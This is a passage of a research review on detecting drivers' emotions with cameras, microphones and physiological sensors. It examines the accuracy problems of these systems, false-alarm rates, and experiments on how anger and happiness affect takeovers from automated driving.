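Surveys cover many more people but don't record the seconds before a crash. Christine Wickens and colleagues at Canada's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health analysed survey answers given by 12,830 Ontario adults between 2002 and 2009. According to *Angry drivers have a higher risk of collision, new research shows* (2016), nearly a third reported minor aggression such as swearing, yelling or rude gestures. About 2% had also made threats, or had hurt someone or damaged another car, or tried to. Just under 8% had been in a collision in the previous year.

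People who reported no aggression had the lowest odds of a collision. The odds were higher with minor aggression, and another 78% higher for those who had also been seriously aggressive, after adjustment for age, sex, alcohol, cannabis and other factors. This rise with each level of aggression is consistent with aggression causing collisions. But the seriously aggressive group was only 2% of the sample, or about 250 people, who probably had a few dozen collisions between them. Some may have made their threats in a roadside argument about the collision. Drivers reported both their aggression and their collisions, so the dispute over shared method applies here too.

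*Aggressive Driving and Road Rage*, a report for the AAA Foundation by Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues (2025), gives more recent figures. In a representative survey of 3,020 American drivers, 96% had done something aggressive at the wheel in the past year. This includes a lot of fairly ordinary behaviour, such as glaring at another driver or speeding up as a traffic light changed from yellow to red, which was the most common behaviour at 82%. Some 39% had tailgated to make someone speed up or move over. About 11% reported violent behaviour, which covered ramming a car, forcing one off the road, getting out to confront a driver or following one in order to do so.

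It is hard to tell whether aggressive driving is becoming more common. On questions also used in a 2016 report, the share of drivers reporting any aggression rose from 78% to 81%, and the share reporting road rage from 4% to 7%. Reported tailgating fell from 51% to 39%, while angry honking rose from 45% to 66%. Steinbach and colleagues caution that the two surveys used different methods.

They also asked the 2,312 people who admitted to driving aggressively how they had felt the last time they did it. With more than one answer allowed, 72% said they had been annoyed or frustrated, 49% anxious, 48% angry and 37% calm. The most common motive was to avoid a dangerous situation, which applied at least sometimes to 65%, followed by getting somewhere faster, at 55%. People may not remember their feelings accurately, and they may prefer to describe their driving as self-protection. But if the answers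 are roughly right, a system that detected only anger would miss about half of the aggressive driving.

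## How a car estimates its driver's emotion

The coders in the naturalistic studies could replay a clip as often as they liked, but a car has to judge its driver's emotion during the trip, from the data its sensors collect in time for it to act.

### From a signal to a decision

In the earlier example, a camera films the driver quarrelling on the phone. The software must first find the face in each frame. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) did this with a program that locates the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. They then straightened the face and cropped it to a small square image.

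Next, the software has to extract information about emotion from the image. It can measure features that researchers chose, such as how far the eyebrows are lowered or how tightly the lips are pressed. Alternatively, a neural network can learn from labelled examples which patterns go with which emotion, and then analyse the whole image.

Other signals go through the same step. In *Detecting Emotional Arousal and Aggressive Driving Using Neural Networks*, Nahid, Tila and Seecharan (2024) recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They split the signal into a slowly changing level and rises lasting seconds, then calculated the average, maximum and variability of each.

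The software then produces a score for each emotion, or one for valence and one for arousal. Scores for single frames are unreliable, since a driver who says "oh" may look surprised for a fraction of a second. Researchers usually smooth the scores or the features over time. Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overt Reactions*, used a filter that suppresses facial movements faster than about one cycle every ten seconds. Smoothing this strong makes lasting irritation easier to see but hides most of a brief fright. It also delays the estimate, because five seconds after a driver becomes angry, half of a ten-second average still comes from before the anger began.

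Finally, the car compares the score with a threshold. Nahid and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as emotional arousal. A lower threshold flags more angry drivers but also more calm ones.

### What each signal costs

| Signal | Equipment | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Cabin camera, with infrared for night driving | Darkness, sunglasses, a turned or lowered head, a blank expression |
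| Voice | Microphone | Silence, road noise, music, other people talking |
| Heart rate | Watch, chest strap or electrodes | Movement, poor contact, physical effort |
| Skin conductance | Wristband or electrodes on the fingers | Movement, heat, caffeine, mental workload |
| Brain activity (EEG) | Cap or headband with electrodes | Electrical interference, movement, drivers unwilling to wear it |
| Steering and pedals | Sensors already in the car | Bends, traffic and personal habits |

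Steering and pedal sensors are the cheapest option, and movement is the only one of these signals that a car can usually get from drivers in other vehicles. But during conditional automation the driver isn't steering or using the pedals, so these sensors record nothing about the driver and cannot help the car prepare a takeover request. Published results for this kind of signal may also overstate how well it works. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) retested one method for detecting drowsiness from the car's movements and got worse results than those first published.

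Sensors worn on the body work badly when the driver moves. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025), 32 participants drove a simulator using only the hand without sensors, which would be impractical in a real car. Nahid and colleagues planned to record 100 trips with wristbands but got complete data for 83.

Cameras are cheap and need no contact with the driver, but their position matters. Ngo and colleagues filmed people from the steering wheel, the rear-view mirror and the pillar beside the windscreen, but analysed only the wheel camera's footage because parts of the face were hidden from the other two. Microphones are cheap too, but they would miss a driver who is silently angry after a phone call.

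### Acted emotions in parked cars

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded *InCarEmo*, one of the newest public datasets made for this purpose, with 25 participants in parked cars. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 2,000 dialogues on subjects such as traffic and trip planning. After some training in acting, pairs of participants performed the dialogues as driver and passenger. The dataset has 3,600 clips, lasting 7.5 seconds on average, in which the speaker is neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised or anxious.

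Three annotators labelled each clip independently and agreed very closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their agreement shows that the acting was clear, but not that anyone felt the emotion. Participants re-recorded any clip in which a face was hidden, the speech was unclear or the expression did not fit the intended emotion, so the dataset leaves out many of the cases that would be hardest for a real car.

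Yang and colleagues tested their systems on clips of people who were not in the training data. The best system combined video, sound and a transcript, and labelled 82.25% of the test clips correctly.

| Signals used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 41.69% |
| Video | 70.99% |
| Voice | 73.80% |
| Video and voice | 81.13% |
| Video, voice and transcript | 82.25% |

Combining video with voice clearly helped, but the transcript added only about one percentage point. If the test set had 355 clips, a size that fits all five percentages, that last improvement was four clips. A tenth of 25 participants is two or three people, so choosing different test drivers could easily change the scores.

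The best model using infrared images alone, which would be useful at night, reached only 56%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 75.58% from video and text without any training on the dataset. Stronger models have since replaced it, so a general-purpose model might now match the specialised system. Even with a better model, it would remain unclear how well acted anger represents real anger.

Researchers use actors because they need many examples with known labels, but even acted emotions can be hard to recognise. In *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Liu, Mengke and colleagues (2026) artificially paired acted speech with road images, and their intervention system identified only 63.8% of the emotions in the speech.

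### Why 97% accuracy does not carry over to the road

*Emotion recognition for semi-autonomous vehicles framework* (2018) reported a much higher accuracy, about 97% for nine emotions, including anger, fear and anxiety, using 14 EEG electrodes. Its data came from experiments designed to elicit emotions. More recent work shows several ways software can reach such scores without being able to recognise a new driver's emotion.

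Emotion-estimating software may be tested on people who were also in its training data, which can inflate its accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example with 30 people and 20 segments of EEG from each. When a random tenth of the segments is held out for each test, most people appear in both the training and test data, and accuracy is 97.0%. Holding out all of one person's segments for each test lowers accuracy to 71.0%, and to only 50% for some people. The second test is the relevant one for a new car, which has no data on its buyer.

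Models that estimate emotion from speech also become less accurate with speakers they were not trained on. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) retested seven published model configurations, first with the same speakers in the training and test data and then with different ones. Accuracy fell by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a collection with only four speakers, but accuracy also fell from 80% to 50% for a model tested on 107 speakers. The most robust model had first been trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, and in its best case its accuracy fell only from 97% to 90%. High accuracy on new speakers is therefore possible, at least in recordings of actors in a quiet studio.

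In many EEG experiments, people watch clips chosen to produce an emotion, and the clip determines the label. A network can therefore give the right label by recognising the clip, without detecting any emotion, even for a new viewer. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published systems on new viewers, using either familiar or unfamiliar clips. Accuracy was 2 to 44 points lower with unfamiliar clips, after a correction for effects of the test procedure. They consider this drop a minimum, because an earlier stage of training had already exposed the networks to every clip. A system in a car would have no set of familiar clips to recognise, because a driver may be angry about anything.

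The published summary doesn't show whether either problem affected the 2018 result. But a figure of 97% is little evidence of how well the software would work in a car unless both the people tested and the causes of their emotions were new to it.

A change of camera alone can make face-reading software fail. Van Elburg and colleagues tried a second program whose developers had reported excellent scores on standard image collections. It labelled every face in the simulator neutral, and it did the same with the researchers' own faces when they made exaggerated expressions at a webcam.

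Results from real roads are much more modest. Nahid and colleagues had 20 drivers aged 18 to 30 wear a wristband on ordinary trips of about five miles and choose a word for their mood afterwards. They counted "stressed", "fatigued", "angry" and "happy" as arousal, and only "calm" as its absence. Counting fatigue as arousal is odd because Russell's circle puts sleepiness at the opposite end. The network classified 65% of test trips correctly, but the description gives no indication that the test drivers were excluded from training.

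Even 65% accuracy may be no better than giving the same answer for every trip. The reported precision and recall were both 0.73. If this means that 73% of the trips labelled aroused really were, and that the network found 73% of the aroused trips, then missed trips and false alarms each equal 27% of the number of aroused trips. Together these errors make up the 35% of trips the network got wrong, so about 65% of all test trips were aroused (0.35/0.54), and always answering "aroused" would have been just as accurate.

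### When the face stays neutral

Ngo and colleagues studied weaker but genuine reactions. They put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car and gave them a word puzzle to play on a tablet. Occasionally, participants had to ask the car for music, order food through it or respond to an alert. The car sometimes made errors meant to cause surprise, confusion or frustration, such as playing an artist with a similar name, ordering the wrong food or repeating a false alert that participants couldn't switch off.

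After each interaction, participants rated from 1 to 7 how unexpected, confusing and frustrating the car's behaviour had been. The ratings mostly confirmed that the method worked, although the interactions meant to confuse and those meant to frustrate differed clearly only in how frustrating people found them. The emotion labels are therefore partly based on what participants reported, which is an advantage over using acted emotions.

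Facial movements differed on average between normal and unexpected behaviour, and between the three kinds of reaction. Parted lips best separated the types of event, and blinking best separated the reactions. But participants were giving voice commands, and some of the frustrating events made them repeat a request, so talking may explain part of the difference in their lips. Some participants hardly reacted. Ngo and colleagues compared group averages and did not test whether software could classify a single reaction, as a car would have to.

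Van Elburg and colleagues applied recognition software to individual faces. They had 32 people ride in a moving simulator that behaved like an automated car and turn a knob to show how comfortable they felt. Comfort fell most when the car cornered and braked sharply with a pedestrian crossing ahead. They analysed 24 people's faces during that event, which each person experienced twice. The software classified 15 of them as neutral throughout. It classified eight of the other nine as happy at some point and four as surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression.

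The software does not seem to have been at fault, because van Elburg and colleagues watched the videos and found no visible reactions that it had missed. Most faces didn't show the discomfort. People in a simulator know that they are safe, so a real near miss might produce stronger expressions, and discomfort is not the same as fear. Still, a car that relied on this software would have classified most of its passengers as feeling nothing and several as enjoying themselves.

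The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2019. As Braun and colleagues summarise it, evidence from different populations shows that facial expressions of emotion are not universal and depend heavily on context. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and other people rarely do. But drivers may also scowl at low sun or a confusing sign, and a furious driver may look blank. Ngo and colleagues cite research in which people smiled when frustrated, so smiles can mislead too.

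If this objection is right, more training data will not solve the problem, because software could learn to label every expression exactly as human annotators do and still be wrong about what the driver feels. The high agreement between InCarEmo's annotators therefore does not refute the objection.

### Several signals, context and a personal baseline

Supporters of emotion sensing can reply that a car can use more than the driver's face. Braun and colleagues cite a comparison of commercial systems that concluded that combining several sensors works best. InCarEmo's results support this, but the benefit is probably smaller with real drivers, because an actor performing an angry line matches face to voice, while a real driver may sound furious and look calm.

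Context may help a car estimate emotion more than measurements of the driver do. In Ngo and colleagues' experiment, the simulated car had just played the wrong music, so there was good reason to expect annoyance even without analyzing the driver's face. Van Elburg and colleagues trained networks to predict how comfortable people said they were, and counted a prediction as correct if it came within one to two points on the ten-point scale. The predictions were correct 55.5% of the time using skin conductance alone, 62.9% using the car's acceleration alone, and 65.1% using both.

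The car's movements were thus a better guide to its passengers' comfort than their bodies were. One reason is that every run used one of a few fixed patterns of movement, which a network could learn, so the advantage might be smaller on new roads. But the result raises a difficulty for the reply, because if most of the estimate comes from context, the car may not need to measure emotion at all. The phone quarrel is a harder case, because nothing about the road or the car would explain the driver's anger.

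A personal baseline accounts for differences between people. One driver's skin conductance at rest may be higher than an angry driver's, so Nahid and colleagues also gave their network the difference between each driver's calm and raised values. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) used tiny eye movements to recognise the emotions reported by 60 volunteers, who were not driving. On people new to the system, its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 75.5 out of 100. The researchers then explored calibrating the system to each person.

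Emotion is harder to recognize in daily life. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) tested a network on 24 people who wore smartwatches that measured their pulse. An app asked them from time to time whether they had felt an intense emotion a few minutes earlier, and collected 3,066 answers. For people who were not in its training data, the network's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was between 0.45 and 0.48, compared with 0.46 for random guessing. The pulse signal was usable, because the same kind of network scored up to 0.88 at distinguishing movement from stillness.

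Kunc and colleagues then trained a separate network for each person on their first days of data and tested it on later days. The score rose to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing. The improvement was statistically significant but small, even though the network only had to detect intense emotion, not name it. A car could collect more data over the years, but someone would have to label it, and few drivers would want to answer questions about their feelings after every trip.

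### Differences between groups of drivers

Average accuracy can hide large differences between drivers. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded eight of their 32 participants, some because their comfort ratings were inconsistent and others because the software could not read their faces reliably, a problem they attribute to glasses, looking down and skin tone. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their pulse signals were too poor, and warn that the optical sensors in watches can also work less well on darker skin.

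The most detailed recent audit concerns drowsiness detection, not emotion. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from the European research project ALFIE in November 2026, describes tests of six models on about 2,000 images of alert and drowsy drivers. The researchers tested each model on both the full camera image and the cropped face, making 12 configurations. Annotators had labelled each driver's perceived ethnicity and gender, and whether they had glasses or facial hair.

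In every configuration, the highest and lowest F1 scores among ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points. Scores were most often among the lowest for African and Middle Eastern drivers. The models detected drowsiness significantly better in men than in women in seven configurations. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men. In nine configurations, detection was significantly worse for people with glasses.

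The models also did significantly better on bearded drivers in nine configurations, although a beard does not make tiredness easier to see. The researchers suspect the models learned accidental patterns in their training images. Two models seemed fair on average only because they performed close to chance for everyone.

These figures do not show how large the gaps would be for emotion, but some gaps are likely because emotion software also depends on a clear view of the eyes and mouth. Van Elburg and colleagues describe research on "display rules", the habits people learn about how strongly to show a feeling, which differ between cultures such as those of Japan and North America. These differences are a further problem for emotion recognition that drowsiness detection largely avoids. A camera that worked equally well on every face could still underestimate the anger of drivers who have learned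 to hide it.

### How many alarms would be right

Even very accurate software would raise mostly false alarms if the emotion it looks for is rare. Suppose drivers show strong emotion for 0.2% of driving time, the earlier rough estimate from the crash studies. Suppose also that the software detects 90% of these moments (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 95% of all others (its specificity). This accuracy is far better than any result above for real feelings.

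Out of 100,000 moments of driving, 200 would then involve strong emotion, and the software would detect 180 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other 99,800, or 4,990 moments. Only 180 of its 5,170 alarms would be right, which is about 3.5%. In general, if p is the share of time with the emotion, the share of alarms that are right is:

(p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

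A car that judged its driver's emotion every ten seconds would make 360 judgements an hour and raise about 18 false alarms. Its specificity would have to be about 99.8% for half of its alarms to be right.

How much smoothing helps depends on how independent the car's errors are. Suppose the car acts only after three alarms in a row, and a strong emotion lasts long enough to cause them. If errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, or about 0.01%, and the chance of three correct detections would be 0.9³, or 73%. About 92% of the combined alarms would then be right. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a driver whose relaxed face looks stern will look just as stern ten seconds later. If the three judgements always agreed, the combined alarms would still be right only 3.5% of the time. A personal baseline could remove errors that smoothing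 cannot, which is another reason to use one.

Milder anger is more common, so a larger share of alarms would be correct. There seems to be no good measurement of how common it is, so the table uses an assumed figure of 5% of driving time.

| Target | Share of time | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emotion | 0.2% | 90% | 95% | 3.5% |
| Milder anger, equally easy to detect | 5% | 90% | 95% | 49% |
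| Milder anger, easier to miss | 5% | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| Milder anger, also easier to confuse with other states | 5% | 60% | 90% | 24% |

The last two rows are more realistic than the second, because mild irritation shows less on the face and looks more like concentration. Nahid and colleagues argue that false alarms are preferable to missing an aggressive driver, since they allow the car to act early. That is reasonable if the car only leaves a little more room in front, but much less so if a voice tells the driver to calm down, because at the rates in the last row, about three out of four drivers who heard it would not be angry.

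## How emotion affects taking over from automation

Detecting a driver's anger helps with a takeover only if angry drivers take over differently from calm ones. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran what seems to have been the first experiment on how emotion affects takeovers, reported in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance*. They concluded that pleasant emotions lead to better takeovers, and later papers often repeat this. But the result is fragile, and later experiments have conflicted with it and with one another.

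### Two film clips and four seconds' notice

Du and colleagues recruited 32 university students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students sat at a desktop simulator and watched two four-minute clips, chosen to produce the same emotion, while the simulated car drove itself. The anger clips showed shootings in *Schindler's List* and *Cry Freedom*, and the sadness clips showed deaths. The happiness clips were scenes from *Bruce Almighty* and *Big Fish*, and the calm clips showed city views, trees and flowers.

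Towards the end of the second clip, a voice called out "takeover" and a red icon appeared. The car was then four seconds away from roadworks, a cyclist, a police car on the shoulder or a swerving vehicle, and the student had to move into the left lane. Each student did this four times, once per emotion, in an order that varied between students.

Takeover time ran from the request until the student turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed a pedal by 10%. The measures of takeover quality were the highest acceleration, the highest jerk and the lowest time to collision before the car crossed into the other lane. Acceleration was calculated as √(a_forward² + a_sideways²), so hard braking and a sharp swerve both raised it. After each takeover, the students rated the valence and arousal they had felt during the clips. Du and colleagues analysed the takeovers by these ratings and left out the neutral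 ones.

| Average | Unpleasant, low arousal (such as sadness) | Unpleasant, high arousal (such as anger) | Pleasant, low arousal (such as calm) | Pleasant, high arousal (such as happiness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, s | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Peak acceleration, m/s² | 6.56 | 6.14 | 5.85 | 3.95 |
| Peak jerk, m/s³ | 113 | 115 | 94 | 42 |
| Lowest time to collision, s | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

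Neither valence nor arousal significantly affected takeover time. Pleasant emotions were associated with lower peak acceleration (p = 0.04) and lower peak jerk (p = 0.01), but time to collision did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Du and colleagues explain the smoother driving with the broaden-and-build theory that pleasant emotions widen attention and bring more possible actions to mind. A happy driver might then notice the free lane sooner and steer into it gently. The researchers could not check this because they did not track the students' eyes.

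The comparison between angry and calm drivers matters most for a car that senses anger, and their averages were close. Their average peak accelerations differed by 0.29 m/s², with standard errors of 0.81 and 0.62. Most of the apparent benefit of pleasant emotions came from the happy group, although the interaction between valence and arousal was not significant.

### How well the result holds up

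Du and colleagues tested four outcomes but kept the usual significance threshold of 0.05, whereas Abdu and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.0125 for their four comparisons. The published test statistics imply p-values of about 0.014 for jerk and 0.044 for acceleration, so neither result would be significant at 0.0125. A milder correction may be justified, because the hypothesis about pleasant emotions concerned only the three measures of quality. At 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, the result for jerk would narrowly be significant, but the result for acceleration still would not.

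The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem. The students rated their emotions after the takeover, and a near miss could have made them remember the film as less pleasant. A link between unpleasant ratings and rough takeovers may therefore not mean that emotion affected the driving. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the event may have influenced the ratings. Analysing the takeovers by film would avoid this problem, because the researchers had fixed the order of the films beforehand.

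*Examining the impacts of drivers' emotions on takeover readiness and performance* (Du, Ayoub and colleagues, 2019) appears to report an earlier analysis of the same experiment, with 24 participants. There, calm drivers were the smoothest and kept the longest time to collision, while angry drivers felt least ready and drove most aggressively. In the 2020 version, happy drivers were the smoothest, and calm drivers had a slightly shorter time to collision than angry ones. The two analyses used somewhat different measures, but a robust effect should not change this much with a few more participants.

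The method of producing anger adds to the doubt, because anger at a shooting in a film is probably mixed with horror and grief, and nobody on the road is to blame for it. Drivers at a desktop simulator also feel no force when they brake or swerve, so they have less reason to be gentle than in a car.

### Why a smooth takeover can be dangerous

Low acceleration and jerk usually mean a comfortable ride, but they can also mean that the driver braked too gently. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the speed limit in the experiment, a car four seconds from roadworks is about 63 metres away. A driver who reacts after 1.88 seconds has 33 metres left. If the other lane is full, the driver has to stop. Braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in about 20 metres. With much smoother braking at 3 m/s², the car hits the barrier at about 24 km/h.

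The averages may reflect such a conflict. The happy group had the lowest acceleration and jerk but also the shortest time to collision, although the differences in time to collision could be due to chance. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers in an unpleasant mood may have braked abruptly to save themselves, which would have kept them further from the hazard.

The time-to-collision results are also flawed, because Du and colleagues left out the five takeovers that ended in a crash. Leaving out a crash raises the average time to collision for that emotion, which makes driving with that emotion look safer than it was. Five crashes in about 124 takeovers are too few to compare crash rates across the four emotions.

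### Later experiments on anger, happiness and stress

The clearest evidence that anger impairs takeovers comes from *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* (2024), a simulator experiment with 47 taxi drivers, some angry and some calm, in a partly automated car. Sometimes the car signalled them to take over, and sometimes they had to notice the problem themselves. In both situations, the angry drivers scanned a narrower part of the scene, were slower to look towards hazards and took longer to take control. They also kept less steadily to their lane.

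Partial automation normally requires the driver to watch the road, so narrowed attention may do more harm there than at Level 3. Du and colleagues point out that a takeover request directs the driver's attention to the road, which may be why emotion did not affect takeover time in their experiment.

In another experiment, reported in *Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency* (2023), 36 people played an online game until the car asked them to take over. Angry and neutral drivers reacted equally fast, but the angry ones then drove faster, took longer to change lanes and turned the wheel less. *Exploring the Influence of Anger on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles* (2020), a Virginia Tech thesis apparently based on the same experiment, calls these lane changes riskier. It infers from the neutral drivers' lower speeds and larger steering angles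 that they started changing lanes earlier.

In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) found no overall effect of emotion on takeovers. They had 48 students write for 12 minutes about a happy experience, an infuriating one or the previous day, and then drive a simulated Level 3 car. A small robot beside the student announced the takeovers, sometimes with a wrong detail. Takeover time averaged 3.63 seconds for angry drivers, 3.55 for happy ones and 3.39 for neutral ones. Peak jerk was lowest in the angry group and highest in the happy group, the reverse of Du and colleagues' result, but neither difference was significant.

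This null result is only weak evidence that anger makes no difference. The angry students rated their anger at just 3.13 out of 7 after writing, and 1.44 by the end of the experiment. Zieger and colleagues did find that average jerk depended on the combination of emotion and the robot's reliability (p = 0.02). But they tested 14 measures of driving, and average jerk is a poor measure of abruptness because positive and negative values cancel out.

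When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the traffic scene to test awareness, happy students scored 52% on average, compared with 72% for angry students and 71% for neutral ones. This doesn't fit well with the theory that happiness broadens attention.

A Chinese research group also found signs that happy drivers may be at risk. In *EmoTake*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2024) had 26 people watch emotional videos in a simulated car travelling at 60 km/h. When the car was 100 metres from an obstacle, it signalled them to take over, which gave them six seconds. Each person did this 12 times. Happy or excited drivers reacted faster than angry or frightened ones, but they felt less ready, and observers rated the quality of their takeovers lower. They also came closest to a collision.

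In *ViE-Take*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 252 takeovers from 21 people using much the same method. Pleasant emotions were again associated with a shorter time to collision. However, observers gave the worst quality ratings to takeovers by drivers in an unpleasant mood, including angry and frightened drivers, so the group's two experiments gave opposite results for anger.

Gu and colleagues suspect that the happy drivers were more absorbed in their videos. The videos meant to cause boredom came from a university mathematics course, while those meant to cause happiness included *Tom and Jerry* and a variety show, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of happiness from that of distraction. The correlation between valence and time to collision was only −0.16, and Gu and colleagues calculated it as if the 300 takeovers came from 300 different people.

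Researchers also disagree about how to interpret steering angles. Gu and colleagues treat the smaller angles of angry and frightened drivers as a sign of a better takeover, while the Virginia Tech thesis treats smaller angles in angry drivers as a sign of a riskier one. A small angle can mean that the driver steered early and gently, or that they did not steer enough, so researchers can learn little from it unless they also know how close the car came to the obstacle.

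Stress seems mainly to affect steering. In the 2026 thesis *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu had 30 people take over driving under no, low or high stress. High stress made them worse at keeping to their lane on both motorways and city streets, and more cautious on motorways. A lasting tendency towards unstable emotions may also affect steering. In *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024), 42 drivers watched films that caused negative emotions, and their steering after the takeover request varied with their level of emotional instability.

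None of these experiments isolates fright. Gu and colleagues put fear and anger in the same category, although frightened and angry drivers behaved very differently in manual driving. The takeover may also cause the emotion. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites an experiment in which 102 students felt more stress and more unpleasant, aroused emotions when warnings were shorter. A driver who seems calm ten seconds before a request may therefore be frightened during the takeover.

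Anger may also prompt drivers to take over when they don't have to. When taking over was optional, the angry taxi drivers were more likely to switch the automation off, and they then drove more aggressively and refused to give way. In *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger*, 313 people read about situations in a highly automated car and rated how willing they would be to take over. They were more willing when the driving environment conflicted with the goal of their trip. An impatient driver might therefore take control because the car is staying behind a slow lorry. Better takeover requests would not prevent this, because the driver would be taking over without one.

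### How a readiness model works

A takeover-readiness model estimates how well a driver would take over from the car if prompted now. Its inputs can include where the driver is looking, what else they are doing, their head and hand positions, and the traffic around the car. The output may be a takeover time, a quality rating or a simple "ready" or "not ready". The car then needs a decision rule to turn that output into an action.

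None of the earlier takeover models surveyed by Gu and colleagues used emotion as an input. *DeepTake* (2020), a well-known early model by Pakdamanian and colleagues, used a neural network to predict whether a driver would take over, how quickly and how well. According to the survey, its inputs were eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, the car's state and what else the driver was doing, and its data came from 20 people. Deo and Trivedi used five cameras to record the gaze, posture, hands and feet of 11 people on Californian freeways, and rated readiness to take over on a five-point scale.

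EmoTake needs only a cheap webcam and data from the car. For each prediction, other programs extract facial movements, eye movements, head pose and upper-body posture from the previous ten seconds of video. The network compares how these signals change over time and predicts the driver's readiness, reaction time and takeover quality. For people who were not in the training data, it predicted readiness correctly 91.7% of the time, reaction time (short, medium or long) 88.5% of the time, and quality on a five-level scale 81.7% of the time.

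The readiness figure is less impressive than it looks, because participants said they had not been ready in about 75% of takeovers, and a model that always predicted "not ready" would be right that often. Yet observers gave 58% of the takeovers one of the top two quality ratings. A model can therefore predict quite accurately whether drivers feel ready without identifying the takeovers that will go badly. The models in ViE-Take, which analysed images of the face directly, reached at best about 80% for readiness, 65% for reaction time and 48% for quality.

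Other recent work predicts takeover performance from attention and mental workload. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) predicts reaction time and subjective and objective takeover quality from the driver's awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity. In the Delft thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) predicts takeover time and uses it to adjust how much notice the driver gets.

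A simple calculation shows how an emotion estimate could affect such a warning. Suppose takeover times follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the driver then needs m seconds to complete the manoeuvre. To leave enough time in 99% of takeovers, the car must give a warning of

W = μ + 2.33σ + m

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, μ was 1.66 seconds and σ was 0.44, so the first two terms add up to 2.69 seconds. If the manoeuvre takes three seconds, the car must issue the takeover request about 5.7 seconds ahead. If an emotion estimate explained 10% of the variation in takeover times, which is more than most of the evidence suggests, it would reduce σ to about 0.42 and shorten the average warning by only 0.05 seconds. The benefit could be larger on real roads, where drivers don't expect a request every few minutes and some may respond very late, but only if emotion helps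 identify those drivers.

The car needs a different rule for deciding whether to stop instead of handing over to the driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed takeover is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The car should then stop if the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. If the car estimates a 0.5% chance from the driver's gaze and activity, and anger doubles it to 1%, the car should still hand over. Anger changes the decision only if the estimate without it is between 1% and 2%.

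### Does emotion improve the prediction?

Researchers could test whether emotion helps by training the same model with and without an emotion estimate and comparing the two versions on new drivers. No published study appears to have done this. Gu and colleagues came closest when they tested EmoTake by removing one type of input at a time.

| Input removed | Readiness | Reaction time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
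| None | 91.7% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Facial movements | 87.2% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Eye movements | 87.9% | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Body posture | 89.7% | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Head pose | 90.4% | 85.1% | 80.3% |

Removing facial movements reduced accuracy the most on all three measures, by 4.5 to 7 percentage points. With 312 takeovers, that is roughly 14 to 22 more wrong predictions. Gu and colleagues describe the difference from removing the other inputs as not significant.

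The test shows that the face contains useful information, but that information may not be about emotion. EmoTake does not estimate whether the driver is angry or happy. It uses measurements of 18 facial muscle movements, including blinking, which can also reveal that a driver is tired, talking or laughing at a video. The model had no input describing the video, so a laugh might have helped by showing that the driver was absorbed. A system with data about what was on the screen might gain much less from the face.

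A stronger test would use drivers who did several activities in each mood, so that a model could learn the effects of mood and activity separately. *A multimodal driver monitoring benchmark dataset for driver modeling* may offer a starting point, because its simulated drives were designed to produce different emotions and included memory games and takeovers. The emotion input would have to come from sensors, since a car cannot rely on a questionnaire filled in after the takeover. Sensor estimates would probably help less than the driver's own rating, because sensors recognise emotion poorly in new people.

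### Emotion, warning time and secondary tasks

The 2023 experiment with the online game tested the effects of both emotion and warning design. Drivers reacted faster to higher-pitched sounds with more repetitions. Anger made no difference to their reaction time, but it did affect how they drove afterwards. This evidence suggests that designers who want quicker takeovers would gain more from changing the sound than from detecting anger.

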